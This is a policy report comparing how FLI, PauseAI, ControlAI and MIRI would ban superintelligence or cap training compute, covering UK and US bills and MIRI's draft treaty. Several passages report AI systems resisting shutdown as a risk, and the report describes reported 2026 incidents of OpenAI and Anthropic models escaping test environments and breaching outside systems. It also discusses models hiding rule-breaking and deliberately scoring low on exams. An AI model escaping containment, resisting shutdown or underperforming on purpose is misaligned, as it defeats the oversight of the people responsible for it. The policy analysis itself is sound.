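# How the Future of Life Institute's demands compare with those of PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI

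## The four organizations and what they ask for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to stop companies from building the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence. FLI is an American think tank, PauseAI an international protest movement, ControlAI a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers, and MIRI a research institute in Berkeley, California. All four warn that AI could cause human extinction, but they differ on what the law should forbid. FLI and ControlAI want to ban superintelligence, which does not exist yet, while PauseAI and MIRI would also stop training runs of a size that companies already carry out.

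Until recently, these demands appeared mostly in open letters and on placards. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that by September 2026, lawmakers in both the United Kingdom and the United States were proposing bills to ban superintelligence.

### Frontier AI, superintelligence and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that PauseAI uses as its yardstick, was at the frontier in 2023 but is now far behind it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a person, though researchers and companies have never agreed on one definition.

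Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to the definition above FLI's 2025 statement on the subject, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in full in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. FLI's press release for the statement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a slightly lower threshold, AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that was brilliant at science but poor at persuasion might meet the second definition but not the first. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page defines the term by power instead of skill, as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation.

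PauseAI and MIRI tie their demands to the amount of computing used to train a model. During training, a program runs huge quantities of text and other data through a network of numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the output. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total for the whole run is the model's training compute. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Ten thousand of them at full speed would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft international agreement cites an estimate that, as of 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4.

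Compute appeals to policymakers because an inspector can estimate it before a training run starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the amount of computing a dangerous system would need, as MIRI points out, so a fixed threshold would grow weaker each year.

### Why the groups expect humans to lose control

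The worry starts with how developers make these systems. They train a modern AI by rewarding certain behavior, rather than writing its goals in line by line, and test the result from the outside. The model may end up pursuing something its makers didn't intend without the tests revealing it. With a weak system this is a nuisance, since people can correct it or switch it off. A system that outperformed its operators at hacking, persuasion and planning could prevent them from doing either. It would also have a reason to, whatever its goal, because it couldn't pursue that goal once switched off.

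MIRI concludes from this that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods. ControlAI holds that such a system could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to contain or control it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti, imagines swarms of autonomous systems that could overpower governments and their security services.

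Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement, would make the problem worse by leaving people less time to notice a mistake and undo it. In an interview in Sabah's *Yapay zeka uzmanından dünyayı sarsacak uyarı* in November 2026, Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, said that some laboratories are trying to build systems that do research independently, and that an "intelligence explosion" will follow if they succeed.

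Campaigners gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped the environment where it was testing their hacking skills and had compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes both this incident and a later disclosure by Anthropic, whose models had got into the systems of three organizations. The Anthropic case looks more like an accident than an escape, because a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Both incidents are good evidence that leading companies can fail to contain their current systems. They are much weaker evidence about whether a far more capable system would permanently escape human control, and it is hard to think of a safe experiment that would settle that question.

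Some critics reject an earlier step in the argument. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI when FLI published its statement, called it a "Stop AI" letter and had previously said that he did not expect even AGI any time soon. In an exchange that thezvi also records, the policy analyst Dean Ball disagreed with FLI's Max Tegmark about the nature of intelligence. Ball also feared that a worldwide ban would require a global body with almost unchecked power.

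### The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Its *Our people* page lists the physicist Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive, and Tegmark, a professor at MIT, as founder and chair. Of the 38 staff on the page, 20 work on policy, covering the US federal and state governments, the European Union, the UK, the United Nations, South Korea and the Middle East.

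FLI is by far the richest of the four organizations on the available figures. Elon Musk funded its first grant program soon after it opened, but most of its wealth comes from crypto tokens given in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million, while BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reports that FLI sold the tokens for around $500 million. Neither is a strong source. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page gives no figure, but it calls Buterin the institute's largest donor by far and says he has no part in its decisions. Buterin has since distanced himself from FLI. BingX reports that he had expected it to sell no more than $10–25 million worth of the tokens, and that he objects to its shift from existential risks in general to cultural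 and political advocacy about AI.

The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show spending of $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on marketing and communications, and $5.0 million on payroll. One donor provided 99% of the year's revenue. This must be the Lightcone Foundation, a related organization with Aguirre on its board, because it gave $45.2 million. FLI describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment but held only $5.7 million in assets of its own at the end of the year, so the foundation probably holds the endowment. FLI refuses money from governments, Big Tech and any company trying to build AGI, including Musk's SpaceXAI.

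The Future of Life Institute's demand is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* page now lists him as chair of the board and Maxime Fournes as chief executive. Fournes is a former machine learning engineer who previously ran the French chapter, according to PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*. The *About Us* page lists organizers in 13 countries, including Germany, Nigeria, Kenya, Australia and Canada. Volunteers do much of the work.

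PauseAI is far smaller than FLI. By its own count, it ran on less than $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026, when it warned supporters that its money would last only until October. In February 2026, PauseAI and a new group named Pull the Plug organized a march in London that drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

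PauseAI US is a separate organization from the global PauseAI and has its own leadership. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) identifies Holly Elmore as its founder and executive director. The two organizations are easy to confuse, partly because the global one lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters and says it coordinates their work internationally. Their finances also differ. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) page records a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US. From here on, "PauseAI" means the global organization.

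In its *PauseAI Proposal*, PauseAI (2024) asks for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It wants a treaty that every UN member signs and an international agency to approve new training runs. Its core demands have stayed the same since. When the French chapter called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* described the march's aims as a pause on the most advanced AI until someone can guarantee its safety, and a binding treaty with independent verification.

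### ControlAI

ControlAI focuses on lawmakers. It says it has briefed more than 400 of them in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany since November 2024, and that over 125 UK lawmakers and over 30 Canadian ones support its campaign. Supporting the campaign does not commit them to vote for a law. ControlAI also helps members of the public write to their representatives and works with journalists and online video makers.

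The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, states ControlAI's demand most exactly. According to Mondaq, the bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence. It would also have the government monitor and restrict precursors, meaning resources or inputs that developers could use to build such a system. The bill defines superintelligence by the damage it could do to national security through overpowering or evading the authorities, whereas FLI defines it by comparison with human abilities.

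Miotti writes that ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with US congressional offices of both parties. According to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report, the group advised on the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced. Miotti says he does not oppose AI in general, which he calls vital for defense, science and economic competitiveness.

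### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI is older than FLI, which bills itself as the oldest AI think tank in the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For most of its history it did mathematical research on how to make advanced AI safe. It now tries to persuade governments and the public that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

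MIRI's demand is the most detailed of the four. Its Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty of fifteen articles, which the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (GPT-4's training used more than ten times that amount) and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes. MIRI offers the draft as an example of what states could agree on and does not expect them to adopt it all at once.

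### From a six-month pause to a bill in Parliament

The main texts and events came in this order:

- March 2023: FLI publishes an open letter that calls for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI.
- 2024: ControlAI publishes *A Narrow Path*, its plan for keeping humanity safe from superintelligence.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's president, publish the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
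- October 2025: FLI releases the Statement on Superintelligence. (The press release on its website carries a date of March 2026.)
- November 2025: MIRI publishes its draft agreement.
- 8 September 2026: Sobel introduces the UK bill.

FLI's position changed a good deal between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 it wanted a short pause that would have immediately affected the leading companies. Its 2025 statement sets no time limit but covers only superintelligence. thezvi, who signed it, reads it as leaving ordinary AI development alone for now. PauseAI still uses GPT-4 as its threshold, as FLI did in 2023.

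| Organization | What it would stop | Until when | Who would act | How it campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Development of superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | Governments, though the statement names none | Open letters with famous signatories, polls, advertising, lobbying |
| PauseAI | Training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | People know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control, which may never happen | All UN member states by treaty; single countries can start now | Street protests, local volunteer groups, emails to politicians |
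| ControlAI | Development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, with limits on precursors | No end date | National parliaments, then an international agreement | Briefings for lawmakers, draft bills, messages from constituents |
| MIRI | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research that leads toward superintelligence | No fixed date; long enough to research safe designs | The US and China first, then other states | A draft treaty and a book for the general public |

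## What FLI and ControlAI would prohibit

FLI and ControlAI would both ban a kind of AI system based on what it could do, and neither would limit the size of training runs. FLI's statement would let companies continue nearly everything they do now, but ControlAI's draft bill would also criminalize some current research.

### FLI's Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it. An accompanying paragraph defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". FLI released the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

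Outperforming all humans is a high bar, because it means beating the best specialist in each field. A system with one serious weakness, such as long-term planning, might not meet the definition. Today's chatbots would stay legal, as would any successors below that bar, including AGI that only matched people. A specialized tool could be far better than any human at its one job, as chess programs have been for decades, without being close to superintelligence. FLI intends the prohibition to be this narrow. Hardin writes in the press release that the signatories want controllable tools for health, energy and education, and that they are not asking for AI development in general to slow down.

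Nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so the statement would work as a ban until someone does. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed it, understates this effect in the same release when he describes the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and says it is not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense.

FLI leaves out the hard parts of a law, including which tasks to test, what margin would count as significant and who would do the testing. It also doesn't explain when development begins. A prohibition could plausibly take effect when a company announces superintelligence as its goal, runs small experiments toward it, or starts the training run that finally produces it. It is also unclear what should happen to a developer who violates the prohibition by accident.

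The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* introduces Dean Ball as a former White House adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan. According to thezvi, Ball objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He has a point, since people who agree on one sentence may well disagree about prison terms or inspectors in data centers. But FLI presents the statement as a way to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a petition can do that without being a workable law.

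### Aguirre's compute limits and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, has been more exact than FLI itself. His 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human* argues for closing the "gates" to AGI as well as superintelligence. He would therefore stop companies earlier than the statement would, before they build systems that match people.

Aguirre would do this with a worldwide cap on computing. An appendix to *Keep The Future Human* gives an example with limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running it. A hundred thousand H100 chips at full speed can do 10²⁰ FLOP per second, so they would reach the training limit in just under four months. The training limit is somewhat less than a hundred times the computing behind GPT-4, and a thousand times the threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. The limit on running matters because developers can get more out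 of a finished model by letting it work faster or reason for longer. *Keep The Future Human* suggests that a governor, like the one on an engine, could hold a model below a set speed.

He also has rules for counting FLOP, which would close some loopholes. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, adds to the model's total. If a company used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁶ to fine-tune it, the model would exceed the limit of 10²⁷. If a small model learns from the output of a large one, which is called distillation, the training of both counts. But when people train several trial models and use their own judgment to discard most of them, the discarded ones don't count. A company could therefore use far more than 10²⁷ FLOP on research, as long as no single surviving model exceeded the limit.

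Aguirre predicts in *Keep The Future Human* that "Tool AI", meaning systems that people use for particular purposes and can control, would still be an enormous industry under the caps. He thinks these systems would carry risks, but that good governance could probably manage them.

FLI holds the copyright to the essay and receives corrections to it, but Aguirre alone signed it, and the numbers in it are his. They are a good guide to how FLI's leadership thinks, but signing the 2025 statement did not mean endorsing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because the statement contains no compute limit.

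*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is closer to an institutional position. FLI's copy is dated 26–28 January, New Orleans, and in March the Future of Life Institute (2026) presented the text as the shared principles of a broad coalition. More than 300 organizations have signed it. Coalition texts are usually compromises, and one participant, the technology institute of the American union federation AFL-CIO, supported only the declaration's "spirit" and attached a list of demands about work.

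The Declaration repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence almost word for word and gives no definition. Its neighboring principles go further than the 2025 statement because they cover much weaker systems:

- Developers must not design AI that can copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.
- Powerful systems must have an off-switch that lets their operators shut them down promptly.
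- Highly autonomous systems need independent review before development starts, if it isn't obvious that people could control them.

The rule on self-improvement is the most important for the frontier companies. A system no better than a good human engineer could start recursive self-improvement, and the 2025 statement would not apply to it until the process had nearly finished. The Declaration would forbid the design at the outset. But like the statement, it is a list of principles, and it doesn't define "autonomously" or specify who would do the reviewing.

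### The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI published its draft of the bill on 7 September 2026, the day before Sobel introduced it, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it, as ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* notes.

Parliament does not appear to have published its own text of the bill, so the clause numbers below come from ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The official version may differ. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. But the definition Mondaq (2026) quotes from the bill as introduced is almost identical to the draft's, and the law firm Pinsent Masons also describes new criminal offences to back up the ban.

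#### Definition and offences

Clause 2 defines an AI system broadly, as one that can adapt its behavior in ways its developers did not fully specify. Under clause 3, such a system is a superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralize, displace, circumvent or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police, or make them ineffective. A system can meet this definition without having harmed anyone or having a goal of doing so.

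Clause 7 makes it an offence to develop a superintelligence, or help develop one, intentionally or recklessly. Developers can't defend themselves by showing that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary code of practice or was a side product of other research. Clause 9 prohibits deploying or operating a superintelligence. Both clauses bind the Crown, so the British armed forces and intelligence agencies would have to obey them too.

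#### The rules on precursors

In practice, the bill works mainly through its rules on three kinds of precursors. Precursor resources are measurable inputs such as compute. Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. Precursor accelerants are technical goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build.

The bill puts no cap on compute, but it would have the Home Secretary, the UK's interior minister, pick out the main suppliers of AI computing. Each of these would have to record who its customers are, how much computing they receive and, if known, what they want it for. All suppliers would have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law.

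The draft lists four precursor skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money or credit, and developing dangerous technology such as biological or nuclear weapons. A skill counts only if the system can exercise it with little or no meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would write rules to prevent "material" improvements in these skills, defined as those an expert evaluator would consider meaningful. Developers would have to filter their training data and avoid rewarding a model for the forbidden behavior.

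The only accelerant named is automated AI research and development, which Clause 14 bans outright. In this kind of work, AI systems help set the direction or methods without a person approving each important stage.

These rules would cover a good deal of current AI work. Under clause 7, deliberately making a model materially better at hacking independently counts as helping to develop a superintelligence, even if the model is far from superintelligent. The clause on dangerous technology also lists vehicles that could cause physical harm, so a literal reading might cover software that designs cars by itself. In an interview reported by California Insider, Miotti said that a ban could leave "many benign specialised AI applications" untouched. That seems right for a program that reads X-rays, but it is less clear for a coding assistant, because a model that gets better at finding and fixing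 software faults will often get better at exploiting them.

The draft bill includes some safeguards against overly restrictive rules. Before making the rules on skills, the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament which threats they address and why they go no further than necessary, then review that assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer would have to be proportionate to the risk. Ministers would still decide how much of ordinary AI development remained legal.

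#### Penalties and the regulator

| Conduct | Maximum penalty in the draft |
|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence | Life in prison for individuals; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Automating AI research and development | The same |
| Failing to take the required precautions on skills | A fine that the Home Secretary would set later |
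| Concealing information, obstructing inspectors or ignoring an order to stop | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Failing to keep or supply records on compute | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure |

A company with a turnover of £50 billion could face a fine of £5 billion for the most serious offences, and about £7 million more for each day the offence continued. The court would also confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction. Employees who took part could also be guilty, unless they did not intend to contribute to the offence, could not have known that they were doing so, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. The Home Secretary would have to set up a scheme that lets developers report accidents without fear of prosecution if they had taken the prescribed measures.

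Some of the draft needs rewriting. The clause on fines for failing to take precautions refers to clause 13(7), which covers the Home Secretary's duty to review the assessment, but the offence is in clause 13(9). As written, the draft sets no penalty for a developer who ignores the precautions, although a prosecutor could still use the failure as evidence of recklessness.

Under the bill, the Home Secretary would authorize inspections and issue orders, and would remain responsible even after delegating the work to another public body. The bill creates no new regulator, whereas ControlAI's earlier brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposed a dedicated one. Giving the job to the Home Office fits a bill that treats superintelligence as a threat to national security, but the Home Office would need to hire or borrow people who can evaluate a frontier model.

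The bill applies where a substantial part of the technical, computational or organizational work happens in the UK. An American company working entirely in America would commit no offence, but a London laboratory that designed a model and trained it in a Texas data center would probably be covered.

ControlAI doesn't ask all its supporters to endorse a prohibition. Its *Campaign Statement*, which lawmakers sign, calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" and doesn't mention one.

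### Outperforming humans or defeating the state

The two definitions both cover the most capable systems. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, takes FLI's to mean systems that can outthink people in every strategic domain, including persuasion, hacking and politics. Such a system could very likely get around the police and the army, so it would be illegal under both texts.

FLI's statement and ControlAI's bill would not prohibit all the same systems. The bill would cover an autonomous hacking system that could shut down Britain's military communications but couldn't write a decent essay or plan a dinner party. FLI's statement wouldn't, because the system is hopeless at most cognitive tasks. FLI would prohibit a system that surpasses every human at everything, even if its makers kept it in a sealed building with no connection to the outside. Under the bill, its makers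 could argue that it can't damage national security from inside the building. A court might reply that the definition is about the system's capabilities, wherever it is. The draft bill doesn't settle this but should, because every developer accused under clause 7 would have good reason to point to its safeguards.

ControlAI's definition has a political advantage because governments already have ministers, agencies and laws for dealing with threats to the state, but no department for systems smarter than people. Sobel makes the case this way in PoliticsHome, asking what the country would do about systems more capable than its own national security apparatus.

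FLI's definition is easier to test, at least in part, because researchers regularly compare models with human experts at mathematics, programming or medical diagnosis. Nobody can run a trial in which an AI system tries to defeat the British armed forces. An evaluator would have to infer whether it could from skills such as hacking and deception, which is presumably why the bill lists precursor skills separately.

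The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress uses both approaches. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it defines superintelligence as AI that either outthinks people in most fields or could wipe out humanity or leave it powerless. This definition would cover some systems that FLI's statement would not prohibit, such as one that surpasses people in most fields but falls well short in a few.

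### Would anyone see the line before crossing it?

Critics can fairly object that no one can tell where such a limit lies until a company has crossed it. Both bans are meant to stop people from building these systems, but their definitions describe a finished system, and a developer halfway through a training run doesn't know exactly what the model will be able to do at the end. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises this problem for the American bill, under which regulators would have to decide when improvements across a broad range of abilities had become unacceptable.

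Testing the model afterwards may be too late. If it can already deceive or escape its operators, the test is itself dangerous, and a reassuring result may be worthless. According to Mondaq, research by the UK's AI Security Institute suggests that as models grow more capable, it could become harder to detect when they break the rules of the tasks they receive.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets out MIRI's draft agreement, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues warn that AI able to automate AI research might produce substantially superhuman systems within months or a few years. They want to halt progress before anyone builds such AGI. If they are right, a law that forbids only superintelligence would still allow AI that could soon produce it.

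#### Watching for dangerous skills

ControlAI would set the legal limit earlier, so that inspectors look for improvements in hacking or manipulation long before a system could challenge the state. They might still notice an improvement only after it had happened, but the delay would be less dangerous, because people can usually still delete a model that has become somewhat better at hacking. The Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop when a skill was "approaching" a dangerous level, even if the developer had broken no law.

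This is a good reply, but it assumes that skills improve gradually enough for someone to catch them partway, and that evaluators can measure them honestly. It also depends on how strictly the government defines a "material" improvement. A strict definition would probably cover most new general-purpose models, because broad gains in reasoning and programming tend to improve hacking too. If the definition were loose, developers could approach superintelligence in a series of steps that each looked too small to count.

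#### Limiting compute

An inspector can check the size of a training run in advance, so compute limits don't depend on predicting a model's abilities. MIRI's agreement relies on such limits, and Scher and colleagues present it as an example of how the prohibition in FLI's statement could work.

Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set their threshold low. Aguirre's example threshold is a thousand times higher. If dangerous systems become possible at 10²⁶ FLOP, companies could legally build them under his limit.

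A fixed threshold weakens as algorithms improve, so the American bill would let its threshold change. The Standard reports that the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the head of a new federal department would adjust this figure every year. That combination seems sturdier than a definition of superintelligence alone, but it gives up much of the appeal of a ban on superintelligence, because companies passed 10²⁵ operations in their training runs years ago.

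#### Forbidding automated research

The objection applies least to the UK bill's ban on automated AI research, because a company knows whether its employees are directing the research even if it doesn't know how close its model is to superintelligence. But clause 6 of the draft doesn't require human approval to be meaningful, so an employee could approve each stage after barely looking at it. ControlAI could fix this by copying the wording of the clause on precursor skills, which disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory".

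Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also raised the worry behind clause 14. He warned a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon involve little or no human input, which he called a dangerous tipping point. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for international guardrails, greater openness from developers and independent checks on how they manage the risks. He did not propose making automated AI research a crime.

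## What PauseAI and MIRI would stop now

PauseAI and MIRI would stop work that companies are doing today, even at companies with no plan to build superintelligence. Both would let people keep using existing AI models. They mainly restrict training, because that is when a model gains its abilities, and both limit the computation used for it, measured in FLOP. MIRI's limit is a tenth of PauseAI's, and MIRI would also ban some research that needs very little computation.

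### PauseAI's proposal

In October 2024, PauseAI asked for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In February 2025, PauseAI changed this to a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". The new wording no longer refers to a model that was falling behind the frontier, but the limits underneath it hardly changed. In both versions, the pause covers a general AI model that meets any one of three conditions:

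- It has more than 10¹² parameters, which is one trillion.
- Its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Its expected capabilities exceed a fixed level. In the 2024 version this level was GPT-4, and in the 2025 version it is a score of 86% on MMLU.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test for language models covering 57 subjects, such as law, medicine and mathematics. GPT-4 scored about 86% on it, so PauseAI essentially replaced the model's name with its score.

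The Future of Life Institute faced the same problem of definition in 2023, when critics asked what its open letter meant by "more powerful" than GPT-4. In *FAQs about FLI's open letter*, the institute replied that most researchers considered training compute a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause could apply above some threshold. PauseAI puts a number on that threshold and adds the exam score to catch models that get more ability out of less compute.

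PauseAI's rule would have stopped the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, only because the model scores about 91% on the MMLU exam. Its 671 billion parameters are below PauseAI's limit on size. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its training, which is less than half of PauseAI's limit on compute.

This makes the pause broader than PauseAI sometimes suggests. *Mitigating pause failures* says PauseAI wants to ban "only the largest, general models". That was accurate when only the largest models could score 86%, but much smaller ones now can, and the proposal has no procedure for raising the threshold as models improve. PauseAI may well welcome this, since it wants to hold AI at about GPT-4's level, but a politician who agreed to pause "the most powerful" systems might be surprised by how many the rule covered.

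An exam score is also easy to manipulate. Under this rule, a developer would have a reason to want a low score, and could get one by leaving exam-like material out of the training data or teaching the model to answer badly. The developer also has to predict the score before training starts. The limits on parameters and FLOP don't have these problems, because the developer chooses the model's size and the amount of training compute in advance.

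#### Permission for smaller models

PauseAI would also regulate models far smaller than those covered by the pause. An international agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size, and PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example. That is a thousandth of the size limit for the pause, and a model that small can run on an ordinary laptop. If the agency used this figure, it would have to review training runs by universities and small companies as well as by frontier developers.

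The agency would also approve deployments, after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities. A developer might therefore get permission to train a model but not to release it.

PauseAI exempts narrow AI systems, giving image recognition for diagnosing cancer as an example, but doesn't say how narrow a system must be. The exemption covers the pause but not the rule on approvals, so a hospital that wanted to train a large cancer model might still need the agency's approval first.

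For models of any size, PauseAI would also ban training on copyrighted material and make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. It describes both measures as ways to slow AI down. The copyright ban could easily affect more developers than the pause, because language models learn from books, news articles and websites that are mostly under copyright.

### MIRI's compute limits

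MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligence in its first article, much as FLI and ControlAI want. It then adds limits on computing that would apply long before anyone got close to building one. MIRI gives them as follows:

| Activity | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
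| Other training | From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | The chips must move to a monitored facility |

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and works at half its full speed, which is realistic for a training run, 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 556,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $1.1 million. MIRI's ban would start at that size, and its monitoring would start at runs costing about $11,000. Reaching PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $11 million. Many start-ups and some university groups can afford to spend a million dollars on a model, so MIRI's ban would affect far more than a few giant companies.

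#### Why the threshold is so low

The threshold is below the amount of compute used to train several models that people already use. Besides DeepSeek-R1, Scher and colleagues cite gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Under the agreement, nobody could legally train a new model on that scale, although people could keep using gpt-oss-120B.

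Scher and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that setting the threshold too high could let someone build a system that causes human extinction, which is worse than losing some useful AI by setting it too low. They also expect algorithms and data to improve before any agreement takes effect, which would make a model at the threshold more capable, possibly much more so, than one of the same scale today. Negotiators could still choose other numbers.

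This reasoning is sound if a catastrophe is reasonably likely within the next few increases in scale. Someone who thought dangerous systems were a long way off would see large, certain losses and little benefit. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would give up beneficial uses of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and sacrifice the American lead in the technology.

#### Further training of existing models

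Developers usually train a language model first on a huge body of text (pre-training), then to follow instructions, work through hard problems or use software tools (post-training). Without a separate limit on post-training, a company could take an existing model already trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP and make it considerably more capable.

MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP allows modest changes to existing models. A law firm could adapt a model to its own documents, because this normally takes a tiny fraction of that amount. A frontier company that wanted to spend months training its best model to reason better would quickly reach the limit.

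#### Sixteen chips

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to MIRI, and make up a cluster about as large as a well-funded university lab's. The rule leaves out home computers and nearly all personal use.

Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group with an unmonitored cluster of that size couldn't realistically train a forbidden model from scratch. But it could pass the 10²² FLOP monitoring threshold in about two weeks and the post-training limit in about five months. Both would violate the agreement, and inspectors who only counted chips would probably miss them.

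### Why MIRI restricts research as well

MIRI would restrict research because a fixed limit on FLOP weakens as algorithms improve. Eventually, developers could build a dangerous system with a training run that the agreement permits.

Suppose such a system would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times MIRI's limit, and better algorithms cut this to a third each year. After four years, training it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and during the fifth the amount would fall below the limit. By the end of the ninth year, training it would take less than 10²² FLOP, and a developer could do so without asking for permission.

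Governments could respond by lowering the limits, and MIRI's agreement gives an international technical body the power to update them. But each reduction would bring more people under the rules, until inspectors were checking ordinary offices and homes. PauseAI shares this worry and warns that training a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars or less. Slowing the research would give governments more time before that happens.

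#### What researchers could not do

Article VIII of the draft covers research that moves general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. MIRI lists these areas:

- Training methods that would make general-purpose systems significantly more capable, or that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed to develop them.
- Distributed or decentralized training.
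- AI chips that are faster or more efficient.
- New ways to manufacture AI chips or their components.

The list includes distributed training because it could let people split one training run across many small clusters, each with too few chips to fall under the rule on monitored facilities. Better chips would make a forbidden run cheaper and easier to hide.

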